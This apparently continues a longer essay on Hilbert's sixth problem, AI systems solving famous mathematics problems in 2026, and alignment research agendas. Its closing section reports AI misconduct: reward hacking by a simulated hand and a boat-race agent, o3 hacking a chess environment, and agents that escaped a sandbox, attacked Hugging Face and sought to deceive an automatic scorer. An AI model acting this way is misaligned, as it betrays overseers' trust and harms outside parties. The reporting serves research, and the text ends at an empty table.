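Hilbert's former student Georg Hamel published axioms for classical mechanics in 1909. They state some assumptions that Newton's laws leave out. For example, the twisting effects of the forces on a tiny cube inside a steel beam must cancel, or the cube would start to spin. Hamel made this rule a separate axiom and named it after Boltzmann. His system covers ordinary machines and materials, but leaves out relativity and does not derive the behaviour of materials from atoms.

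Probability was the clearest success. Hilbert had cited work on its foundations by the actuarial mathematician Georg Bohlmann, but the axioms that mathematicians use today come from a book that Kolmogorov published in 1933. They start with a set Ω of possible outcomes and a collection of subsets of Ω, called events. The collection contains Ω itself, the complement of every event, and the union of any finite or infinite sequence of events. Each event A has a probability P(A). In the form now usual in textbooks, the rules are:

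1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
2. P(Ω) = 1.
3. If no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

For one roll of a die, Ω consists of the numbers 1 to 6, and each of its 64 subsets can be an event. If all six faces are equally likely, each has probability 1/6, so the probability of an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. The infinite sum in rule 3 matters when someone keeps rolling until a six appears. The first six comes on roll n with probability (5/6)^(n−1) × 1/6. These probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of never rolling a six is 0.

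The axioms don't determine which probabilities are right for an actual die. A loaded die that shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time satisfies them as well as a fair die does. They also don't specify whether a probability is a long-run frequency, a degree of belief or something else, which probably made it easier for mathematicians to agree on them. *Hilbert's 6th Problem* (2013), a review of the field, considers this part of Hilbert's program essentially fulfilled.

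Hilbert tried to build an axiomatic foundation for all of physics. On 20 November 1915 he presented equations for gravity as part of it, five days before Einstein presented the final version of his own gravitational equations. Hilbert's foundation relied on a theory of matter that physicists soon abandoned.

Hilbert also worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics with von Neumann and the physicist Lothar Nordheim, and von Neumann gave a full set of axioms in a 1932 book. The state of a system is a vector of length 1, and the squares of its components give the probabilities of measurement results. For example, if the state is (0.6, 0.8), the two possible results have probabilities 0.36 and 0.64. This theory covers atoms and molecules whose particles move slowly compared with light, but not the creation and destruction of particles. It also does not specify which physical processes count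 as measurements.

In the 1950s Arthur Wightman and others proposed axioms for quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity and allows particles to appear and disappear. One axiom implies that two measurements cannot affect each other if light has no time to travel between them. It was hard to find a theory that satisfied the axioms. James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and others constructed examples with one or two dimensions of space, but by 2025 nobody had constructed one with three in which particles interact. The Yang–Mills problem on the Clay list is to construct such a theory and prove that its lightest particle has positive mass. The axioms do not cover gravity.

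### Three descriptions of a gas

Hilbert's request about atoms and continua turned out to involve three levels of description. At the lowest level, a gas consists of N identical hard spheres of diameter ε. They move in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy.

At the middle level, Boltzmann's equation of 1872 replaces the individual spheres with a function f(t, x, v), the density of spheres at time t near position x with velocity close to v. The equation is

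∂f/∂t + v·∇ₓf = ∫∫ [f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w)] ((v − w)·ω)₊ dω dw.

The left side describes free motion and the right side describes collisions. The product f(v)f(w) accounts for collisions in which a sphere with velocity v hits one with velocity w and so no longer has velocity v. The product f(v′)f(w′) accounts for collisions that produce a sphere with velocity v. The remaining factor depends on the direction ω between the two centres and reflects that collisions are more frequent when spheres approach each other faster.

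Multiplying the two densities is justified only if the spheres are independent. Kolmogorov defined two events as independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. For example, two dice both show a six with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Boltzmann assumed that spheres about to collide are independent in this sense.

At the highest level, the fluid equations describe only the density, average velocity and temperature at each point. These three quantities are enough if particles collide very often, because the particle velocities near each point then quickly settle into a bell-shaped distribution that the three quantities determine. The fluid equations include the Navier–Stokes equations and the Euler equations, which leave out friction.

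Hilbert did not specify the limit that leads from spheres to Boltzmann's equation. In *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) credit the American mathematician Harold Grad with turning this step into a concrete mathematical question. Grad let the number of spheres N grow and their diameter ε shrink so that, in three dimensions, Nε² stays fixed.

To see why, suppose that one sphere moves at speed 1 through a box of volume 1 while the others stand still. It hits every sphere whose centre lies within one diameter, ε, of its path, so in one unit of time it sweeps out a tube of volume πε². With a million spheres of diameter 0.001, the tube contains about three centres, so the moving sphere has about three collisions. With 100 million spheres of diameter 0.0001, it still has about three, but the spheres fill only 0.005% of the box instead of 0.05%. In the limit, this share falls to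 zero.

### Lanford's theorem

In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that hard spheres that start almost independent follow Boltzmann's equation in this limit. The share of spheres in any range of positions and velocities approaches the predicted share, with probability approaching 1. But the proof works only for a small fraction of the mean free time, the average time between a sphere's collisions. In ordinary air, the mean free time is less than a billionth of a second.

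Lanford traced a sphere backwards in time and added up the contributions of all the collision histories that could have affected it. The spheres are so small that two with a shared history rarely meet again, so almost every history branches like a tree. But the sum may be infinite. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, compare this difficulty, with some exaggeration, to solving y′ = y². If y starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t) = 1 + t + t² + …, which becomes infinite at t = 1.

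Boltzmann's equation also has products on the right side, but the losses offset the gains. In a gas at equilibrium they cancel exactly, so f never changes. Lanford's method does not use this cancellation, so it fails after a short time even at equilibrium.

One also cannot simply apply the theorem again when it stops working. It requires a strong form of independence at the start, but collisions then create correlations, so it guarantees only a weaker form at the end.

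### The long-time proof

In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2024) proved that the spheres follow Boltzmann's equation for as long as the equation has a suitably smooth solution. They divide the period into many short steps. After each step, they separate the independent part of the distribution from the correlations. They do not have to expand the independent part again, because it stays close to the solution of Boltzmann's equation, which by assumption does not blow up. They trace only the correlations back through all the earlier steps.

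They represent each history by a diagram called a molecule, in which nodes stand for collisions and lines for the paths between them. When spheres that already share a history meet again, the diagram contains a loop. Each loop multiplies the number of possible diagrams by at most a power of log(1/ε). But a loop can close only if the spheres are aimed very precisely, and they prove that each loop, on average, multiplies the probability of the history by at most a fixed positive power of ε. Any positive power of ε shrinks faster than any power of log(1/ε) grows, so the total contribution of the correlations vanishes in the limit.

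This is hard to prove when loops are entangled, because closing one can force others to close with no further drop in probability. Deng and colleagues cut each molecule into pieces with one or two collisions and estimate the pieces one at a time. The order is crucial. On a ladder-shaped molecule, the right order gains a power of ε at every rung, while a different order may gain only one power for the whole ladder.

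No order helps if the same three spheres keep hitting one another, because the early collisions determine the later ones. For such cases they use a 1998 theorem by Dmitri Burago, Serge Ferleger and Alexey Kononenko, which limits how many times a given number of hard spheres in unbounded space can collide. A chain of collisions that exceeds this limit must involve another sphere, and the proof can use the fact that the chain's collisions require precise aim.

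Deng and Hani first developed this strategy to study large numbers of interacting waves. The University of Chicago's *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics* reports that their success encouraged Deng to take on the gas problem. The work on waves was therefore a stepping stone, although it was not part of Hilbert's problem.

Reaching the fluid equations requires ever more frequent collisions, so the derivation must hold over a growing number of mean free times. The 2024 theorem gave no explicit estimate of how fast this number could grow. It also required the gas to thin out at large distances, while the fluid limit needs a density that stays above some minimum everywhere. In *Hilbert’s Sixth Problem*, the three therefore placed the gas in a box where a sphere that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. Spheres can return repeatedly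 in such a box, so the theorem from 1998 does not apply directly, and the three had to find a new way to cut the molecules. Using earlier work on Boltzmann's equation, they derived the Euler equations for compressible fluids and the Navier–Stokes equations for incompressible ones.

### An irreversible equation from reversible laws

If every sphere in a gas reversed its velocity, Newton's laws would make the whole motion run backwards. Boltzmann's equation does not allow this, because Boltzmann showed that under it the entropy, −∫∫ f log f dx dv, never decreases. Real gases behave the same way. CCTV's *王虹、邓煜为啥能获菲尔兹奖？* (2026) gives the example of dry ice, which turns into gas that fills a room and never turns back into a block. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that reversible laws could not lead to an irreversible equation.

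The explanation is that the assumption of independence almost holds before two spheres collide but fails afterwards, when their velocities are correlated. Boltzmann's equation leaves out these correlations, and Lanford proved that this is harmless, because the two spheres hardly ever meet again.

Now suppose someone reverses all the velocities. The spheres that collided most recently are about to collide again, and they are correlated. Lanford's theorem does not apply to this starting state, so the entropy can fall without contradicting it. The spheres lose no information over time. The information is missing only from f, which counts how many spheres have each position and velocity but does not record which of them have collided.

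Lanford had therefore answered Loschmidt in principle, and Deng and colleagues extended the answer to times long enough for the entropy to rise substantially. Neither theorem explains why real gases start with their particles almost independent.

### Is this a solution?

Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026, partly for this work. News reports differ on how much of the sixth problem the work solved. 徐 and 谭 (2026), in *新科菲尔兹奖得主邓煜：为中国数学进步感到鼓舞*, write that Deng and his co-authors solved the problem "in the narrow sense", while CCTV calls the work crucial progress.

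Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts that the mathematics is rigorous but objects that the spheres fill a vanishing share of the space, so he thinks the result describes a rescaled gas and not a true continuum. His objection does not show an error, because Deng and colleagues claimed only to derive fluid equations for a rarefied gas of hard spheres. But Hilbert asked about continua in general, including liquids such as water, whose molecules are packed closely together. Bodineau and colleagues agree that deriving the behavior of dense fluids directly from particles is far from understood. Full proofs exist only for particles whose motion includes added randomness.

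The result also depends on smooth solutions. Boltzmann's equation is known to have a smooth solution for all time only in special cases, such as a gas that starts near equilibrium. The step to the fluid equations fails when shock waves form. It also does not cover flows driven by an outside force, including the smooth flow that OpenAI proved in 2026 can break down.

Real molecules also affect each other before they touch. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (2026) extends the derivation from hard spheres to short-range forces. More realistic forces weaken with distance but never quite vanish, and Bodineau and colleagues described the problem for these forces as fully open in February 2026. Molecules also obey quantum mechanics, so even a complete derivation from Newton's laws would not start from the most basic physics now known.

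### Who made the parts definite

Corry has the impression that mathematicians have given the sixth problem less attention than any other on the list. The parts that did well were those that someone had stated precisely. Kolmogorov did this for probability by leaving out the question of what probability means. Grad specified the limit for gases, and after Lanford's theorem the next step was clearly to prove the result for longer times. Jaffe and Witten wrote the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem.

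Hilbert deserves some credit for singling out probability, mechanics and Boltzmann's limiting processes. *Hilbert's 6th Problem* argues that his explanation made the problem more tractable. But Boltzmann had already pointed to the passage from atoms to continua, and specialists made the decisive choices decades later.

Dividing up the problem into separate axioms for separate theories did not resolve Hilbert's worry about whether the assumptions of physics are compatible. The derivation from spheres to fluids helps in one case, since a failure to connect the levels might have indicated a misunderstanding in the existing theories, as Scientific American points out. A much larger gap remains between general relativity, which describes gravity, and quantum field theory, which describes the other known forces. By 2025 physicists had no generally accepted theory that includes both, and nobody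 had turned this gap into a mathematical question as precise as Grad's.

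## AI systems solve problems from the lists, 2026

Specialists had to make parts of Hilbert's sixth problem precise before anyone could solve them. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous problems that were already precise, and in six months they settled two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

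### Two counterexamples

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the first well-known problem from the lists to be solved by an AI system. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős's best arrangements were square grids. In a 10 by 10 grid with spacing 1, 180 pairs of points are one unit apart. But 288 pairs are √5 apart (one step in one direction and two in the other), so shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 gives 288 unit pairs from the same 100 points. Larger grids allow distances that occur in more directions. With suitable scaling, a grid of n points has at least n^(1 + c/log log n) unit pairs for some constant c > 0. This exponent slowly approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true even for the best possible arrangements. Refuting the conjecture requires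 arrangements of more and more points whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

On 19 July Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, refuted the Jacobian conjecture, the 16th problem on Smale's list, with Claude's help. According to the conjecture, every map whose coordinates are polynomials has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

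The counterexample is only 216 characters long, and anyone can check it by multiplying out the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. *黎曼猜想被证明了？* (戴 and 张, 2026) reports that it has three variables. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture is true in one dimension, because a polynomial with a constant derivative describes a straight line. Only the two-dimensional case remains open.

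### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that another model needed 17 more hours to write it in Lean. The agents sent each other almost 5 million messages. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computation cost several million dollars.

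The agents relied heavily on a method that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed while most of the field was using computer simulations. They built a flow from infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution driven by a smooth force. By 2023 they had used layers to make a solution of the frictionless Euler equations blow up, but the combined force was not smooth, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. The agents found a way to keep the combined force smooth. Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

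Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results on closely related problems that he and Alpöge had obtained with several AI models. OpenAI admits that rumours about the pair's work inspired its own attempt and accepts that they were first to solve the Euler problem in three dimensions. Buckmaster's statement seemed to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might also have benefited from the pair's work with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

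The dispute shows how hard it has become to divide credit. But regardless of who deserves credit for the last step, people had already invented the main new method, so the problem had led to new mathematics before any AI system solved it.

### The release of 6 October

A month later OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 the company had given its model. Other reports list 377 or 706 results. The totals above 700 are probably counts of papers, since many problems have more than one, and smaller differences may come from changes to the collection after its release.

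OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. By then OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so in most cases the model was not just searching for exceptions.

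The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. They also criticize the company because it published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems. Without these records for the rest, outsiders can learn little about why the model failed on 90% of the problems.

### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

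In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis by proving that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had previously proved this for at least 41.6% of them. On 20 November, Alpöge released a complete proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean.

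The same day, Sutherland recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written checkers accepted it. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They had also confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.

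*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well. The estimate concerns sums over primes and their powers, such as

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y.

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. For y = 10, the sum is about 9.11 and the other terms add up to about −7.25, so G(10) is about 1.86. Each zero of the zeta function adds an oscillation to G whose size is roughly y to the power of the zero's real part. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) never differs from log 2π (about 1.84) by much more than 0.046√y, which is 46 for y = 1,000,000.

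The hard part is to show that a positive combination of such sums stays below y^(1/2 + 9ε), for every small ε > 0, throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y. An upper bound is enough because a zero with real part above 1/2 would make the total oscillate up as well as down, and it would eventually exceed the bound. The bound therefore rules out such zeros. Because the zeros are paired, none has a real part below 1/2 either.

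The proof of this estimate adapts Stepanov's argument over finite fields. There, one can take derivatives to confirm that a function vanishes repeatedly at a point, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge combined ideas in a simplified setting, and Claude then found a substitute for repeated vanishing in a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. According to 凤凰网's *Claude宣称攻克黎曼猜想数小时后，斯坦福数学家公布纯人类证明* (2026), a sum over the numbers up to X needs a chain of about √X links, or 1,000 if X is a million.

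Alpöge published only a four-page note alongside the code. He mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages but later called the number a joke. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages (*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. The shorter proof also passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

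In early December, number theorists still had no complete account they could read from beginning to end. Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on 13 statements it does not prove, and *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves out the main arithmetic bound.

### The human draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the problem for 12 years and did not use AI. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) describes the draft's strategy. In 1998 Connes found a formula that relates primes to zeros, but he could prove it only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tries to extend it to all primes. He then measures distances between functions so coarsely that only zeros in a strip around the critical line contribute to the formula, and he makes the strip as narrow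 as he likes.

About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several readers had used AI models to find possible errors, and he said he could not guarantee that the strategy works. Brian Conrad, who had been reviewing the manuscript for months, described it as "undergoing major revision", according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The draft is not yet a second proof. If Masullo can repair it, it might be valuable because it takes a different route and its author can explain it.

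### Answers without a readable theory

Williams quotes Tao as saying in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Gowers had valued the question about R(k) for a similar reason. Neither expected a correct proof to come before anyone could explain its ideas.

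Tao may still be right, since linking Stepanov's argument to chains of theta lifts looks new. In late November, Williams thought the proof was too long and rough to tell whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere.

De Toffoli and Duede go much further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so the Lean files do not qualify. Mathematicians do hope to get this from a proof, but it seems too strict as a definition. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on those that need only the versions of it in Alpöge's files, even if no one has understood the proof.

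Long before AI, mathematicians also had proofs that nobody fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, fills tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that no human had ever understood all of it. When the company Axiom Math used AI to formalize the proof in November 2026, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

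The best evidence against the critics comes from the October release. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which says that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This limits the error in counting primes up to x to about x^(7/8), compared with about √x under the full Riemann hypothesis. For x = 10^24, the limits are about 10^21 and 10^12, out of roughly 2 × 10^22 primes. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences follow from this weaker result.

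Experts had worked through the proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). They found unexpected connections between familiar concepts, but no new concepts. Others soon built on the proof. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists Kontorovich's direct Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, an improvement by Baiying Liu, and an extension to the zeta functions of number fields by Dean Cureton, Jesse Thorner and Axiom Math. People also quickly produced a readable proof that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable over the rationals.

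The quasi-Riemann proof was easier to understand than Alpöge's, partly because OpenAI published it as a paper. It also used techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, so some of its first readers already knew them well. Alpöge's proof is far longer and draws on more fields. People will probably understand it eventually, given how much Sernau shortened it in five days, but the shortened version is still a Lean file and doesn't explain the proof.

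An AI system's Lean proof and its prose version may not contain the same argument. *Faster-than-power-law decay of order parameter correlations in the two-dimensional RP² model* (2026) presents a theorem about a model from physics, and the proof came entirely from AI. Its author warns that the written proof may not match the Lean one exactly. The written proof could therefore have a gap even if the theorem is correct.

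The British mathematician Kit Yates is more optimistic about learning from machines. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a 2016 move by the program AlphaGo that Go experts first took for a mistake and then studied. The comparison is encouraging, but a single move is much easier to study than thousands of linked theorems.

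### Publishing results and choosing problems

The independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published recommendations on 29 September. OpenAI says it followed the group's advice in preparing the October release, and it set rules for revising and citing the papers. It was also looking for a site run by the mathematical community that would meet the group's guidelines, and it promised better citations and clearer exposition in future.

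The company also plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major AI results. These may help with the problem Thurston saw in foliations, which newcomers avoided because they thought he had already solved everything. A doctoral student whose topic is among the 372 problems has reason to worry about the same thing, even if most of the theory remains to be worked out.

Several people now argue that choosing questions matters more than it used to. Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, wants mathematicians to rethink how they decide which questions and answers matter. The paper on the physics model, whose author contributed only the questions, suggests that asking questions may become the important human task, at least until AI asks better ones.

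If people need the answer to a problem, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis, the answer is just as useful when an AI system finds it, and it may arrive sooner. If they chose the problem because they expected its proof to require a new theory, an AI system may now solve it without developing that theory. People who compile lists could guard against this by trying their problems on AI systems first. If a system solves one in a few hours, known methods were probably enough, and the compiler can look for a harder question.

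They could also ask for the theory directly, but Hilbert warned against looking for methods without a definite problem in mind. It may be better to follow each machine proof with definite questions about how far its method extends. For instance, Alpöge and Claude's proof covers the zeta function and its closest relatives, Dirichlet L-functions. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) points out that it does not cover all L-functions. Number theorists who try to extend the proof will have to find out which parts of the argument are essential, though an AI system may well extend it first.

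## Problem lists in AI alignment, 2014 to 2026

Alignment researchers began publishing problem lists in 2014, when theory was their only way to study the systems that worried them. Most entries on these lists are closer to Hilbert's sixth problem than to his tenth, because they name an aim without saying exactly what would count as achieving it. Much of the work on these entries has gone into finding definite questions within them.

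### MIRI's technical agenda

In December 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released a technical agenda titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems on which people could make progress immediately and few others were working. Solutions had to help make AI systems safe, not just more capable. The problems also had to be unsafe to hand over to an AI system. For example, a system with reasons to deceive its programmers should not design the safeguards against deception.

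Soares and Fallenstein wanted an account of what a reliable AI system should do, rather than a working system, and their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but it shows what a practical chess program is meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein's problems called for a similar account of reliable AI, so solving one often meant finding the right question.

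One of Soares and Fallenstein's problems concerns a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, even though the copy is bound to make the same move. To reason correctly, the program has to work out what would follow if it made a move that, being deterministic, it will not make. Soares and Fallenstein asked for a theory of such "logical counterfactuals" but could not say what form it would take.

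MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) names six supporting papers. According to a 2016 note, MIRI gave the agenda its present title to distinguish it from a second one about machine learning. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant reorganized the problems around the idea that an AI system is part of the world it reasons about. They presented them mainly as sources of confusion and gave no tests for whether one had been solved.

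### What logical induction solved

The agenda's clearest success concerned logical uncertainty. A person may know which program a computer is running and still be unsure of its output because they haven't had time to work it out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that fact, so a consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

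Soares and Fallenstein asked how a limited reasoner could approximate consistent probabilities for all mathematical statements, and what probabilities it should start from. They admitted it was unclear which properties a good answer should, or even could, have. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues therefore collected properties proposed over the decades and looked for one criterion that would imply many of them.

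Their criterion treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Suppose shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" sell for 30 cents for every n. A trader who sells a share for each n will have to pay out $1 only about one time in ten, so she gains about 20 cents per share on average. The criterion requires, roughly, that no trader with a fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits, so the price must settle near 10 cents.

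Traders also force the prices to respect logic. If Goldbach's conjecture costs 40 cents and its negation 50, buying both costs 90 cents, and exactly one of them is worth $1. This works even for statements that nobody can prove or disprove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls the theory the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, explains that a simpler market that paid only for proved statements would measure provability, and by Gödel's theorem some statements and their negations would both be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by valuing a trader's shares in every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with what has been proved so far.

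They also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget and combines their orders. Because each trader's strategy must respond continuously to prices, there are always prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing.

The resulting probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. The algorithm also learns to trust its own future beliefs while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference. This is relevant to another of MIRI's problems, which is how a system can trust a smarter successor that reasons as it does. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents such a system from proving that its own kind of reasoning is consistent, but the system can still assign a high probability to the claim that no proof shorter than a given length reaches a contradiction.

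Garrabrant and colleagues called this a partial solution. The algorithm is far too slow to use, it does not decide what to think about, and most of the guarantees hold only in the long run. The theorems are proved, but whether the criterion captures good reasoning is a matter of judgement, as is whether Turing's machines capture calculation. Turing's analysis convinced almost everyone, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues claimed to have captured only "a portion" of good reasoning. Developers train today's language models by quite different methods.

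### What MIRI later said of its research

In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research, most of it unpublished, that aimed to build AI on foundations other than today's machine learning. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". He was not sure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI gave up on it partly because progress was too slow for the deadline he thought the field faced.

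In the same update, MIRI described new theories that continued the older work, so the update was not a verdict on the 2014 agenda. One of these theories, infra-Bayesianism, deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be false. But MIRI's confidence in technical research kept falling. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says alignment research is very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority.

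One employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, gave a more favorable personal view, calling the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Both views may be right. The agenda produced good theory, but MIRI wanted that theory in order to build safe systems, and other people built powerful systems without it. The agenda cost little by the standards of AI companies. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, the institute spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year on all its work from 2019 to 2023.

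### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, chose problems that people could test on existing systems. They thought that talk of superintelligence often became speculative and imprecise, so they used a robot that cleans an office to illustrate five problems:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
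- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it must throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, although people can rarely check its choices.
- Safe exploration: it should try out ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

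*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) did not define a solution to any of its five problems, but it suggested experiments. For side effects, an agent could learn to move a block through rooms full of vases, with a new layout each time, to see whether it avoids the vases without being told to. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned four of the five problems into simple games on a grid. Standard learning algorithms earned plenty of visible reward but failed the tests of whether they did what the designer wanted. This was expected, because nothing in the algorithms addressed the difference between the visible reward and the designer's intent.

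Of the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016), scalable oversight probably had the largest consequences. The paper suggested training a model to predict human judgements from a small sample and using its predictions as the reward. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and four others taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to pick the better of two clips about 900 times. OpenAI later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT. The list deserves only part of the credit, because its section on oversight drew on a co-author's earlier essay.

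The same research produced an example of reward hacking, in which a simulated hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping the object.

### Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described six causes of reward hacking. One is that designers reward something that usually accompanies success. For example, an office robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain. Another is that the reward must be computed somewhere in the physical world, so a capable agent could tamper with the computation. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and they proposed ten partial defences.

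At the time, the examples came mostly from theory and games. In an example OpenAI published later that year, an agent in a boat race kept circling to hit the same targets because this scored more points than finishing. By 2025, language models were cheating in more general ways. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly.

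In July 2026 the problem spread beyond test environments when OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Researchers now measure cheating routinely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal reports these results, among others:

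| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
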